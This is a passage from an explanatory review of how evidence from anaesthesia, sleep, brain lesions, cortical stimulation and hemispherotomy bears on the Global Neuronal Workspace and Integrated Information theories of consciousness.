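In the comparison of the three drugs, everyone who received ketamine dreamed and no one else did. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) point out in *Dreaming during anaesthesia* that this makes it hard to separate the effects of dreaming from those of the drug. Ketamine might produce a high PCI whether or not the person is dreaming.

Their review covers 157 studies with 87,866 participants, published between 1921 and 2024. Dream reports vary widely, even for a single drug. In experiments on healthy volunteers, 0 to 77% of people recalled a dream after propofol, 0 to 70% after xenon and 44 to 100% after ketamine. So propofol and xenon don't always prevent dreams. The twelve volunteers who reported nothing to Sarasso's group may have been unusually deeply anaesthetised or unusually forgetful, or the result may reflect the small sample.

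Memory probably explains much of the variation in dream reports. Large clinical trials typically find that 3 to 8% of patients recall a dream, compared with 40 to 80% in many experiments. Surgical patients often receive several drugs and answer questions later, in a busy recovery room. People also report more dreams if someone suggests before the operation that they imagine a favourite place. The suggestion might cause dreams, help people remember them or encourage them to say they had one, and these possibilities have different implications for a theory of consciousness.

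Even a genuine dream may happen in the last few minutes before waking, when the drug is wearing off. A recording from the middle of the operation would then show a brain that wasn't dreaming yet.

A better method is to wake people repeatedly under the same drug and compare the recordings that precede reports of dreams with those that precede reports of no experience. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* did this under propofol. Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues report that it found no difference in EEG complexity. This increases the worry that high complexity under ketamine is an effect of the drug, though some people may have forgotten their dreams, which could have hidden a difference.

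Only seven of the 157 studies looked specifically at brain activity during anaesthetic dreams. Three of the seven used data from Sarasso's 18 volunteers, and *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* appears to use 15 of the same people. These are different analyses of one small experiment, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Feedback from the front of the cortex

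The best-known evidence for a frontal role concerns feedback, the influence of frontal areas on parietal ones. Researchers usually estimate it from the EEG with a measure called transfer entropy. They ask how much the recent past of the frontal signal improves a prediction of the parietal signal, compared with using the parietal signal's own past alone:

$$T_{F \to P} = H(P_{\text{next}} \mid P_{\text{past}}) - H(P_{\text{next}} \mid P_{\text{past}}, F_{\text{past}})$$

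*H* is the entropy of the parietal signal's next value, given the past signals listed after the bar. For example, the frontal signal might be a random series of 1s and 0s that the parietal signal copies one step later. The parietal signal's own past doesn't help predict its next value, so the first term is 1 bit. The frontal signal's past determines that value exactly, so the second term is 0. Transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit from front to back and 0 from back to front.

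The calculation would also give 1 bit if the thalamus sent the random series to frontal cortex and then, one step later, to parietal cortex. In that case, frontal cortex would have no influence on parietal cortex. Transfer entropy is therefore evidence of influence, but it can't rule out a common source.

In waking people, the estimated influence of the front of the cortex on the back (feedback) is stronger than that of the back on the front. *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity Is a Neurophysiologic Correlate* found that this difference disappeared in nine patients under propofol and nine under sevoflurane because feedback fell. A second method of estimating feedback showed the same trend for each drug, but the results varied too much between patients to be significant.

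Lee, Ku and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of frontal-parietal communication by ketamine, propofol, and sevoflurane*, recorded 30 surgical patients as they received ketamine. Ketamine, like propofol and sevoflurane, reduced feedback from the front of the cortex to the back, but it left the influence from back to front largely intact. This was surprising because ketamine acts on different receptors from the other two drugs and has very different effects on the EEG. In *Common brain processes of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness identified* (2013), the American Society of Anesthesiologists called feedback from the front "a crucial building block for consciousness".

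GNWT would predict this fall in frontal feedback if the patients were unconscious. But ketamine often causes dreams, and Sarasso's volunteers all dreamed on comparable doses. If feedback falls in people who are dreaming, the fall can't be what ends consciousness. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that frontal feedback reflects connection to the surroundings, or planning and control, and that the capacity for experience depends on something else.

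They make the same argument about the P3b, a late brain response to sounds that defenders of GNWT have often taken as a sign of ignition. Propofol and ketamine both suppress it. But this suppression is weak evidence against GNWT, which doesn't predict that a dreamer's workspace will ignite for a sound the dreamer doesn't hear. The feedback result is more relevant because researchers calculate feedback from ongoing activity, which should include whatever produces the dream.

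A defender of GNWT could reply that nobody knows how many of Lee's patients were dreaming. In clinical studies of ketamine, dream recall ranges from 0 to 95%. Researchers need to measure feedback and collect reports from the same people to settle this.

Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke volunteers from sedation with dexmedetomidine or propofol. Their 2024 analysis, which Sikka and colleagues summarise, sorted the last 20 seconds before each awakening by whether the person had been aware of their surroundings, had been dreaming or had experienced nothing. With both drugs, transfer entropy from the front to the back of the cortex was lower when people were dreaming than when they were aware of their surroundings. It didn't differ detectably between dreaming and experiencing nothing.

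This is the strongest evidence here against the view that consciousness depends on frontal feedback. With the drug held constant, feedback changes when people lose contact with the world but apparently not when they lose experience altogether. The second finding is a null result, so a small difference could still exist. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* reaches a similar conclusion from the ketamine evidence and treats feedback as a possible marker of connectedness or of the anaesthetic state.

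Studies can also mean different things by "feedback". Casey's group played sounds to people sedated with dexmedetomidine and fitted a model of the connections between frontal and temporal areas. When people were disconnected, the estimated feedback in response to ordinary repeated sounds was stronger. This is compatible with weaker feedback in ongoing activity, but together the two results make it harder to say that disconnection simply reduces feedback. *Windows to Consciousness*, a review of a decade of studies on frontal and parietal connections, also started from the view that the evidence for a common effect of different anaesthetics was unclear.

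Other long-distance connections may be more closely related to experience. *Brain-scale cortico-cortical functional connectivity in the delta-theta band is a robust signature* describes recordings made inside the skulls of the same patients during wakefulness, REM sleep, deep sleep and deep propofol anaesthesia. Distant areas were more coordinated at slow frequencies in wakefulness and REM sleep than in deep sleep and anaesthesia. People in REM sleep are usually dreaming and disconnected from their surroundings, so this coordination seems to persist without contact with the world. The result fits GNWT, which requires long-distance communication, but the measure doesn't show the direction of that communication, and IIT also expects a conscious cortex to work as a whole.

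### Where the dreaming brain differs from the unconscious one

In a 2022 analysis, Casey and colleagues used 256 electrodes to estimate where in the cortex dreaming differed from unconsciousness. Sikka and colleagues report that, under both dexmedetomidine and propofol, unconscious people had less fast activity relative to slow activity along the inner surface of the brain, at both the front and the back. The difference covered part of the left parietal lobe and much of the cingulate cortex, which runs from front to back above the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres.

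IIT predicts the posterior part of this pattern, which overlaps with the area that Siclari and colleagues linked to dreaming in natural sleep. The anterior part fits IIT less well, though its proponents claim only that the substrate of consciousness lies primarily at the back of the cortex. GNWT can accommodate the whole pattern if the cingulate cortex contains workspace hubs, as Mashour and colleagues allow.

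The comparison between dreaming and awareness of the surroundings is worse for GNWT. Dreaming people had more slow waves in the middle of the frontal lobes than people who were aware of the room. People can therefore apparently dream under anaesthesia while part of the frontal cortex is in a sleep-like state, much as they do in non-REM sleep. However, as with natural dreams, scalp recordings could miss a small group of active prefrontal neurons.

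A study of rats points more specifically to the back. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity in posteromedial cortex in rats* uses recordings of rats awake and under two doses of ketamine. At the lower dose, the rats stopped responding, but their PCI was not significantly lower than in wakefulness. The researchers compared the PCI with the ratio of fast to slow activity at each electrode and concluded that the two were related specifically in posteromedial cortex, on the inner surface towards the back.

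Rats can't report dreams, so this experiment used the PCI as a proxy for consciousness. The results show which area is active when the cortex responds to stimulation in a complex way. They are evidence about experience only if the PCI tracks experience under ketamine, and the main evidence that it does comes from Sarasso's six volunteers.

Another group found that anaesthesia weakened the brain's ability to predict what comes next, and did so more in frontal areas than in sensory ones, the neuroscientist Andre Bastos told Neuroscience News. Bastos concludes that prefrontal areas help to start the ignition that makes sensory information conscious. But connection to the world and consciousness both change between wakefulness and anaesthesia. Casey's results suggest that losing contact with the world could be enough to change frontal activity, so the experiment would need to include anaesthetised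 subjects known to be dreaming.

### Waking rats through the prefrontal cortex

The evidence so far is correlational. *Waking Up is Hard to Do* (Neuroscience News, 2018) describes an experiment in which Dinesh Pal, George Mashour and colleagues tried to intervene directly. They kept rats under sevoflurane at a concentration suitable for surgery and applied carbachol to either the prefrontal or the parietal cortex. Carbachol activates receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the cortex awake.

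Every rat that received carbachol in the prefrontal cortex turned itself upright or tried to, and 4 of 11 became fully mobile, all while still breathing the anaesthetic. None of the rats that received it in the parietal cortex woke up. Noradrenaline, another chemical involved in wakefulness, didn't wake the rats when given at either site.

This is striking evidence that the prefrontal cortex can influence wakefulness. Mashour, who also led the main recent statement of GNWT, presented the experiment as part of the debate over the front and back of the cortex. But the prefrontal cortex has strong connections to the arousal centres in the brainstem and nearby regions, and Mashour suggested that it could be an accessible way to reach them. If carbachol woke the rats by activating those centres, the prefrontal cortex helped restore a background condition for consciousness, and the result doesn't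 show that this region is part of what makes an experience conscious.

In *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* (2021), Huels, Groenhout and colleagues from the same laboratory ran the reverse experiment. They injected tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing, into rats' prefrontal cortex or one of two parietal areas. They then anaesthetised the rats for 45 minutes and timed how long they took to turn upright after the gas stopped.

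| Area | Rats | Average time to turn upright after saline | After tetrodotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 13 | 548 seconds | 957 seconds |
| Parietal cortex, whisker area | 10 | 450 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Parietal cortex, association area | 9 | 526 seconds | 496 seconds |

Only the prefrontal delay was significant. Silencing any of the three areas made the rats lose the righting reflex sooner, so parietal cortex also affects how easily a rat becomes anaesthetised.

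Huels and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that the prefrontal cortex plays a causal role in waking, but their experiment also gives a reason to doubt that it is necessary. The rats with tetrodotoxin in their prefrontal cortex still woke up eventually. The researchers had also kept them awake for 90 minutes between the injection and the anaesthetic, using gentle taps on the chamber and new objects. The injection probably silenced only part of the prefrontal cortex, and nobody measured how completely, so the remaining neurons may have been enough. But if losing that part mainly makes a rat slow to wake, its role looks more like that of an arousal system than a workspace that every experience requires.

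### Waking up and having experiences

These experiments use the righting reflex as a sign of consciousness. A rat on its back that turns over is awake in the ordinary sense, but this doesn't show that it has any experience. Patients in a vegetative state also have periods with their eyes open. And a rat that stays on its back may have dreams, as people on ketamine do. The reflex therefore can't show whether carbachol restored experience, restored behaviour in a rat that was already having experiences, or restored behaviour with little experience.

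Pal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, reanalysed the recordings from the carbachol experiment to measure the complexity of the unstimulated EEG and the fast connectivity between frontal and parietal cortex. Sevoflurane reduced both, as expected, but the drugs then applied to the cortex affected them differently.

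| Treatment during sevoflurane | Did the rats wake? | EEG complexity | Fast frontal–parietal connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Low | Low |
| Carbachol in prefrontal cortex | Yes | Back to waking level | Low |
| Carbachol in parietal cortex | No | Close to waking level | Low |
| Noradrenaline in either area | No | Partly restored | Low |

In the rats that woke, connectivity from frontal to parietal cortex in one fast frequency band fell from 0.022 to 0.014 under sevoflurane, was still 0.014 while they were moving, and returned to 0.022 only after the gas stopped. In the rats that received carbachol in the parietal cortex, complexity at the parietal electrodes fell from 1.0 to 0.81 under sevoflurane, then rose to 0.99, but the rats showed no sign of waking. The first recordings used only five electrodes, so the researchers repeated the prefrontal part of the experiment with 30.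 Only four rats provided usable data, but complexity again returned to its waking level.

The connectivity result is hard for GNWT to explain if the moving rats were conscious, because they lacked the usual fast communication between the front and back of the cortex. It doesn't pose the same problem for IIT, because communication between the front and back is not a good measure of integration within the posterior cortex. A defender of GNWT could say that the workspace was using slower signals, or that the rats were moving about with very little awareness.

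The complexity result is a problem for using EEG complexity to detect consciousness. Either the motionless rats were unconscious and complexity is not enough for consciousness, or they were having experiences that their behaviour didn't show. Pal and colleagues limit their conclusion to observable wakefulness. They couldn't test whether the motionless rats would have responded to a touch or a noise, because the animals were in a sealed chamber.

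The result may not apply to the PCI. Researchers could test this by stimulating the cortex in rats given parietal carbachol and seeing whether the PCI rises too. If it stayed low, that would support the PCI over complexity measured without stimulation. If it rose, the same question would remain, and perhaps only a test in people could answer it, because a person could wake from the anaesthetic and say whether they had dreamed during the period of high complexity.

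### The part played by the thalamus

In an experiment published in 2021, researchers also woke macaques from steady anaesthesia by electrically stimulating the central lateral thalamus, the same target Blumenfeld's group used in people with seizures. They recorded from frontal cortex, parietal cortex, the thalamus and the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that exchange signals with the cortex. They also recorded the monkeys during light sleep and quiet wakefulness, and applied some stimulation that did not wake them from the anaesthetic.

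This design separates the effects of the drug from those of being unresponsive, because the monkeys woke while the drug was still flowing. The researchers compared several measures of the recordings and found that a measure of integration, which they called phi, rose and fell reliably with the monkeys' state, whereas measures of complexity alone did not. When they trained classifiers to tell the states apart, parietal cortex, the thalamus and the striatum contributed more to the classifiers' success than frontal cortex did.

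Both findings fit IIT better than GNWT. But the phi in this experiment is only a proxy calculated from a few recording sites. A classifier can also give a region little weight because that region's signal duplicates information from other regions. If frontal and parietal activity changed together, the classifier might use only the parietal activity, even if both were necessary for consciousness.

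The monkeys were also resting in a dark, quiet room with no task. This avoids the confusion between experience and report that affects many studies of the prefrontal cortex. But without a task, researchers had to infer consciousness from wakefulness, as they did with the rats, and a monkey that seemed unconscious before the stimulation may have been dreaming.

Both theories have concentrated on the cortex, but the thalamus and striatum also contributed heavily to the classifier. These structures may only keep the cortex aroused, in which case they are background conditions and neither theory has to change. But then a large contribution to the classifier doesn't show that a region is part of the substrate of consciousness, and parietal cortex could owe its contribution to arousal too. If the classifier does identify the substrate, then the substrate includes the thalamus and striatum, and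 an account of consciousness limited to the cortex is incomplete.

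## What happens to consciousness when cortex is damaged, disconnected or stimulated?

Recordings from sleeping or anaesthetised people show which regions change when experience changes, but a region can change without contributing to the experience. Brain damage is a more direct test. If a region is gone and the person still has experiences, the region wasn't necessary for them. The loss of an experience along with a region is harder to interpret, because the region may have been part of the experience's neural substrate, or it may only have sent signals to the substrate or kept it aroused.

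Even the safer inference requires that the damage cover the whole region on both sides of the brain, and that someone has checked what the patient experiences. The time since the damage also matters, because other regions may have taken over the lost region's functions.

### Patients who lost most of the prefrontal cortex

Two papers published side by side in 2017 drew opposite conclusions from such patients. Boly and colleagues, a group that includes Tononi, argued that people remain conscious after losing the prefrontal cortex on both sides, so it can't be necessary for consciousness. In *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau defended the prefrontal theories. Lau supports higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as being in it. Its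 supporters usually locate this extra representation in the prefrontal cortex, so the same patients are a problem for higher-order theory as well as for GNWT.

The table lists the main cases that Boly and colleagues cite. The numbers are Brodmann areas, which are regions on a standard map of the cortex. The third column shows how complete the damage to the prefrontal cortex was, as Raccah, Block and Fox define that region in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021). Their definition includes areas 8 to 14 and 44 to 47, and parts of the cingulate cortex such as areas 24, 25 and 32.

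| Case | Damage on both sides | Prefrontal areas not listed as damaged on both sides | Evidence about experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, surgery | 8–12, 16, 24, 32, 33, 45–47 | 13, 14, 25, 44 (although the surgeon reportedly spared only Broca's area and area 6, a motor region) | Behaved normally in company |
| KM, epilepsy surgery | 9–12, 32, 45–47 | 8, 13, 14, 24, 25, 44 | IQ rose |
| Man who fell on an iron spike | 10, 11, 24, 25, 32, 45–47 | 8, 9, 12–14, 44 | Married, worked, raised two children and never complained of perceptual problems |
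| Young woman, cause unclear | Extensive on the right, less clear on the left | Probably some on the left | Perception intact, other frontal functions impaired |
| Psychiatric surgery patients | A different set in each operation, such as 8–10 or 10, 11 and 45–47 | Many in each patient | Remained fully conscious |

Patient A came closest to losing the whole prefrontal cortex, and Richard Brickner, the doctor who described the case, also examined the brain after death. The man with the spike injury is a weaker case because the list of his damaged areas does not include areas 8 and 9, which contain part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Supporters of GNWT and of higher-order theory both consider that region especially important.

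The psychiatric patients show that people can do without several parts of the prefrontal cortex, but not that they can do without all of them at once. Similarly, a person can live without either kidney but not without both. In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, a review that defends prefrontal theories, Michel uses a similar point about redundancy from Odegaard and colleagues to explain why partial damage is unlikely to settle the question.

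The evidence about what these patients experienced is mostly informal. Patient A toured a neurological institute in a group of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. This is good evidence that he was conscious, but it isn't a test of his vision, and neither is a higher IQ or a successful marriage.

It is also hard to know how far these patients' brains had reorganised. The evidence about the man with the spike injury covers much of his adult life. KM's epilepsy may have caused other regions to take over prefrontal functions even before the operation. In 1986 Nakamura and Mishkin reported that monkeys seemed blind after losing the entire frontal cortex and parts of the cingulate cortex beneath it, but in several cases the blindness lasted only a few days. Perhaps other regions took over, or the operation had temporarily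 disrupted a visual system that didn't need the frontal cortex.

Michel adds that the published cases are biased toward patients with less damage, because someone who lost the whole prefrontal cortex would probably die or be impossible to test. Patients with akinetic mutism, which can result from damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, are also hard to test, but they do provide some evidence. They follow people with their eyes but don't respond to commands. According to Boly and colleagues, those who recover typically say that they had been conscious but had no motivation to respond.

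Patient A's case makes it unlikely that being conscious at all requires most of the prefrontal cortex. A defender of GNWT can still argue that Broca's area and the hubs outside the prefrontal cortex were enough to sustain the workspace. But the theory predicts complete loss of consciousness only after the most severe damage to both sides, and a patient with much more damage than Patient A probably could not be tested.

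### Could patients lose experiences without noticing?

Michel argues that reports from these patients can't count against prefrontal theories even in principle. According to GNWT, a person who reports seeing red must have access to a representation of red. The report is therefore evidence that the mechanisms of access still work despite the damage.

This argument defends the idea of a workspace, but not the claim about where the workspace is. If a patient with no prefrontal cortex at all reported seeing red, the mechanisms of access would have to be somewhere else, and the prefrontal cortex would not be necessary for access, however access relates to experience.

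Michel also suggests that patients may not know what they have lost. People can be unaware of even large visual deficits. Studies have found that between 19% and 88% of people who have lost half of their visual field, often after a stroke, don't know it. The prefrontal cortex helps people monitor their own perception, so damage there could both reduce experience and stop the patient from noticing.

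A small loss could easily go unnoticed in this way. But a large one is hard to reconcile with GNWT, because according to the theory people need the workspace to use information flexibly in speech and planning. If Patient A had lost most of his conscious vision, his companions should have noticed him struggling during the tour. A large loss is slightly easier to reconcile with higher-order theory, under which more complex behaviour can continue without experience.

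### Raised thresholds after frontal damage

Controlled experiments have found deficits that casual observation would miss. Many use masking, in which a second stimulus follows a very brief target and stops people from seeing it unless the delay between the two is long enough. In 2009 Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues tested patients with prefrontal damage. *Underwhelming force* (Kozuch, 2021) reports that, on average, the patients needed a delay about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people before they reported seeing the target.

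GNWT predicts this result, because a damaged workspace should need a stronger signal to ignite. But Boly and colleagues point out that the patients saw the targets when conditions were slightly easier. They conclude that the damaged areas may influence how easily a stimulus becomes conscious without being part of the experience. Ordinary objects stay in view for much longer than 20 milliseconds, so the deficit would rarely matter in daily life.

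The damage also affected patients' ratings of visibility more than their performance. Their experience might have been fainter, or they might have become less confident in judging it. An experiment by Rounis and colleagues has the same two possible explanations. After magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, healthy people rated shapes as less clear but identified them as well as before.

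Other experiments suggest that frontal areas influence vision by preparing the visual system. Grosbras and Paus found that a magnetic pulse to the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements and attention, made faint stimuli easier to detect. The pulse came 40 milliseconds before the stimulus, when there was nothing yet to broadcast. Damage to this region can also cause neglect, in which a person or animal fails to respond to things on one side. Michel counts neglect as evidence for a prefrontal role in consciousness, but it could equally be a failure of attention.

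Kozuch argues that if higher-order theory is correct, each part of a visual scene needs a matching higher-order representation. Damage to the area that produces these representations should therefore leave gaps in experience, such as patches of blindness or places where colour or movement is missing, rather than a slightly higher masking threshold. The gaps might be scattered and keep changing, because each prefrontal neuron helps to represent many different things.

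The objection is weaker against GNWT. The workspace takes in one coalition of processors at a time, so damage could make it harder for all contents to enter without excluding any particular one. A better test of GNWT is whether the threshold for conscious perception keeps rising as damage increases. Colás and colleagues found that patients with more damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and its connections needed more contrast to see a faint pattern. If the threshold kept rising, people with nearly complete damage should fail to see even strong stimuli, but there is no sign that Patient A failed to see them.

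### What damage to the back of the cortex removes

Damage to the back of the cortex has much more obvious effects on experience than damage to the front. Damage to the right fusiform face area leaves people unable to recognise faces. Damage to other areas at the back can make the world look black and white, or make movement look like a film with missing frames. Boly and colleagues found little evidence of comparable losses after frontal damage. For example, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking but doesn't usually stop people from consciously hearing speech.

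These cases show that posterior areas are necessary for particular contents of consciousness, but not where consciousness itself arises, because someone who can't see colour is still conscious. People also lose sight when their eyes are destroyed, but nobody concludes that visual experience takes place in the eyes. Under GNWT, posterior areas supply contents to the workspace, so damage to an area should remove the contents it supplies. Both theories therefore predict most of these losses.

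People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals, are blind in part of their visual field. Some of them can still guess where an object is in that area, or which way it is moving, far better than chance. This ability is called blindsight. In an experiment that Michel describes, monkeys with similar damage moved their eyes to a target in the blind area and then kept searching, as if they didn't know they had found it.

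According to IIT, the damage could remove or disable the part of the posterior grid needed to experience that region of space. According to GNWT, the surviving signals could be strong enough to guide an eye movement but too weak to cause ignition. One study slightly favours GNWT. Sahraie and colleagues compared conscious and unconscious vision in a patient known as GY, who performed similarly in both conditions, and found a difference in activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. But the study covered only one patient, and Kozuch notes that researchers dispute whether activity in that area reliably accompanies visual consciousness.

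To show that the back of the cortex is necessary for being conscious at all, researchers would need patients who had lost most of it on both sides, and such patients are extremely rare. Boly and colleagues instead cite a study in which 98% of patients who were still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury had damage to the posterior corpus callosum, the fibres that join the back parts of the two hemispheres. About half of patients in a vegetative state had frontal lobe damage soon after their injuries, but this damage didn't predict whether they would recover.

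Damage to the corpus callosum alone can't explain the loss of consciousness, because "split-brain" patients remain conscious after surgeons cut it to treat epilepsy. The damage is probably a sign of more widespread injury, which may include the connections between the cortex and the structures beneath it.

### Frontal activity without reports

Boly and colleagues also use brain imaging to argue that the prefrontal cortex seems to track conscious perception mainly because people in experiments have to report what they perceive. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye is shown a different picture and the person's experience switches between the two. Frässle and colleagues (2014) compared these switches with a replay in which the picture on the screen really changed. When people didn't have to report the switches, most of the difference in frontal activity between rivalry and replay disappeared.

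Michel reports that two frontal areas remained more active even when people made no reports. The neuroscientist Richard Passingham also objects to the comparison with the replay, because people consciously see the picture change then too. Prefrontal activity that accompanies every conscious change would therefore occur in both conditions, and subtracting one from the other would remove it.

Experiments by Pitts and colleagues are harder for GNWT to explain. People saw shapes whether or not they were relevant to the task, but the P3b, which supporters of GNWT had treated as a sign of ignition, appeared only when the shapes were relevant. Michel accepts that the P3b probably isn't a correlate of conscious perception. However, Sergent and colleagues (2021) found another late response to sounds that remained when people had no task, and traced part of it to the prefrontal cortex.

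Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during binocular rivalry and could tell which picture the animals were perceiving, although the animals made no reports. The philosopher Ned Block replies that the monkeys may have been thinking about the pictures. Supporters of prefrontal theories find it unlikely that bored monkeys would have the same picture-specific thought every time their perception switched. Michel suggests, more plausibly, that the prefrontal cortex automatically computes how confident the animal should be about each picture.

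In two studies, magnetic stimulation of the inferior frontal cortex changed how often people's experience of an ambiguous image switched from one interpretation to another. This shows that frontal areas affect the switching and don't just react to it. But an area can affect which interpretation a person experiences without being part of that experience.

Boly and colleagues support their case with Neurosynth, a tool that combines the results of thousands of imaging studies. Studies of consciousness often find frontal activity. But if one starts with frontal activity and asks how likely a study is to be about consciousness, the association disappears. An invented example shows how both can be true:

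| | Studies | With frontal activity |
|---|---|---|
| About consciousness | 100 | 80 |
| About something else | 900 | 720 |

$$P(\text{frontal activity} \mid \text{consciousness}) = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%, \qquad P(\text{consciousness} \mid \text{frontal activity}) = \frac{80}{800} = 10\%$$

In this example, one study in ten is about consciousness, and the proportion is the same among studies that report frontal activity, so frontal activity doesn't help predict whether a study is about consciousness. By contrast, activity in the fusiform face area is a good predictor that a study involved faces.

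This is a reasonable way to find areas devoted to a particular content, but a poor test of GNWT. The people in nearly all of these studies were awake and conscious. If every experience required the prefrontal cortex, that region would be active in studies on every topic, so its activity would do little to distinguish one topic from another.

Neither side's imaging evidence is decisive. The prefrontal cortex carries some information about what an animal perceives even when the animal doesn't report it, which counts against the view that prefrontal activity is only a by-product of reporting. The later joint experiment tested, among other things, whether the same is true of people.

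### Electrical stimulation of the cortex

Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy often place electrodes on or in the brain and pass small currents through them to find out what each area does. The patient is awake and can describe any effect. Patients almost never report an effect from sham stimulation, in which the team passes no current.

Raccah and colleagues compare brain regions using a study of 1,537 stimulation sites in 67 patients. Stimulation produced a noticeable effect at about 67% of sites in areas devoted to a single sense or to movement, such as the primary visual cortex, where patients may see flashes or shapes. The rate was lowest at the very front of the prefrontal cortex, where stimulation almost never changed experience.

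Some prefrontal regions did respond. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, or the anterior cingulate cortex could produce emotions, smells or thoughts. One report that Boly and colleagues cite describes a strong will to persevere. But these experiences had no clear relation to what was in front of the patient. Raccah and colleagues argue that GNWT should predict that if a patient is looking at a doctor's face and the prefrontal cortex is helping to broadcast it, stimulation will distort the face or make it disappear. They found no evidence of this.

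The result is weaker because we can't expect a small current to disrupt the prefrontal cortex in the same way as the visual cortex, since the two regions represent information differently. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. According to Kozuch, this is less common in the prefrontal cortex, where each neuron also takes part in many different representations.

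Suppose that a current increases the activity of 100 neurons by one unit each. Each neuron counts either for (+1) or against (−1) a particular content, such as a light in one place, so the total change in support for that content is:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i, \qquad w_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

In the visual cortex, all 100 neurons might count in favour of the light, so the total is 100. If the neurons are a random mixture of ones that count for and against the light, as they might be in the prefrontal cortex, most of the increases cancel out and the total is typically about 10, the square root of 100. If thousands of other neurons across the prefrontal cortex also represent the content, the patient may notice nothing.

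This makes silence weak evidence that a region has no role in experience. Boly and colleagues acknowledge that some posteromedial areas, at the back of the cortex, can also be silent when stimulated, although this region is in the hot zone and was among the areas linked to dreaming. A defender of IIT who excludes the prefrontal cortex because it is silent would have to explain why these areas are different.

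Patients may also fail to notice an effect. Researchers usually ask an open question, such as whether anything changed, and someone with neglect might say no. In two studies that Michel cites, stimulating pathways that connect to the frontal lobes caused neglect. The researchers discovered this only because they had asked patients to mark the middle of a line. GNWT supporters Lionel Naccache, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues went further in a 2021 reply to Raccah and colleagues and argued that the stimulation evidence suggests the prefrontal cortex has an essential role in consciousness.

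Stimulating the back of the brain can have a more general effect. Herbet, Lafargue and colleagues report in *Disrupting posterior cingulate connectivity disconnects consciousness from the external environment* that disrupting the connections of the posterior cingulate cortex during surgery cut one patient off from their surroundings. This is consistent with the region having a central role in consciousness, but the patient may still have been conscious, as in a dream.

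### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a large part of the cortex and leave it in place with its blood supply intact. This operation, called hemispherotomy, cuts the connections to the other hemisphere and to deeper structures such as the thalamus and brainstem. The child stays conscious with the remaining cortex. But the isolated cortex receives almost no signals from the senses and can't control the body, so nobody could tell from the child's behaviour whether it has experiences of its own.

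Earlier brain scans had left this possibility open because the isolated hemisphere kept much of its normal coordinated activity, including in the default mode network, which is active during daydreaming. One research group suggested that the hemisphere might be an "island of awareness". But such activity can also persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of them and the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex on one side in the other three. The first recording was made up to a year before surgery, when the children were between 2 and 11 years old, and the second between about seven months and three years after surgery.

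Colombo and colleagues measured slow waves directly and also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the EEG falls as frequency rises:

$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta}$$

*P* is power, *f* is frequency and β is the exponent. Doubling the frequency reduces the power to a quarter if β is −2, and to an eighth if β is −3. A more negative exponent means slow activity is more dominant, as in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics.

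After surgery, slow waves increased and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Neither measure changed significantly in the opposite hemisphere. The researchers compared the exponents with those of 44 children without neurological problems. The isolated cortex had values between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected cortex had values close to those of wakefulness.

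The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the other side of the cortex, but it didn't develop the sleep-like pattern. This suggests that the isolated cortex developed slow waves mainly because it had lost signals from deeper structures. But these waves were smaller and longer than in normal deep sleep, and the isolated cortex produced no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

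Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has little or no awareness, but treat this conclusion as provisional. People sometimes report dreams after deep sleep, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. The researchers also used only 19 scalp electrodes, which could miss a small area with more wakeful activity. Measuring the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in the isolated cortex would be a useful further test.

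The result doesn't favour either theory, because both predict that a cortex dominated by slow waves will have little or no consciousness. The three children with an isolated posterior region would be more informative if activity in that region resembled wakefulness. IIT would then imply that the region could have experiences, while GNWT would probably imply that it couldn't, because it had no connection to the prefrontal cortex. But the region couldn't report anything, so researchers would have to rely on a marker such as the PCI, which was calibrated on whole brains.

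Hemispherotomy also shows how redundancy limits what we can infer from lesions. A child can lose the use of the entire hot zone on one side and remain conscious, but this doesn't refute IIT, because the other side still works. A defender of GNWT can make the same argument about patients who keep part of the prefrontal cortex.

### Could the brainstem be enough?

IIT and GNWT usually treat the brainstem as a background condition that keeps the cortex awake. In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that structures in the upper brainstem combine information about the body, its surroundings and its needs to choose what to do next, and that this is enough for a basic form of consciousness. In his view, the cortex makes experience richer but isn't necessary for it.

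Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cortex. Some of these children are awake and alert, smile and laugh when they seem to enjoy something, and respond differently to familiar people and strangers. If they have experiences, neither the prefrontal cortex nor the posterior hot zone is necessary for all consciousness.

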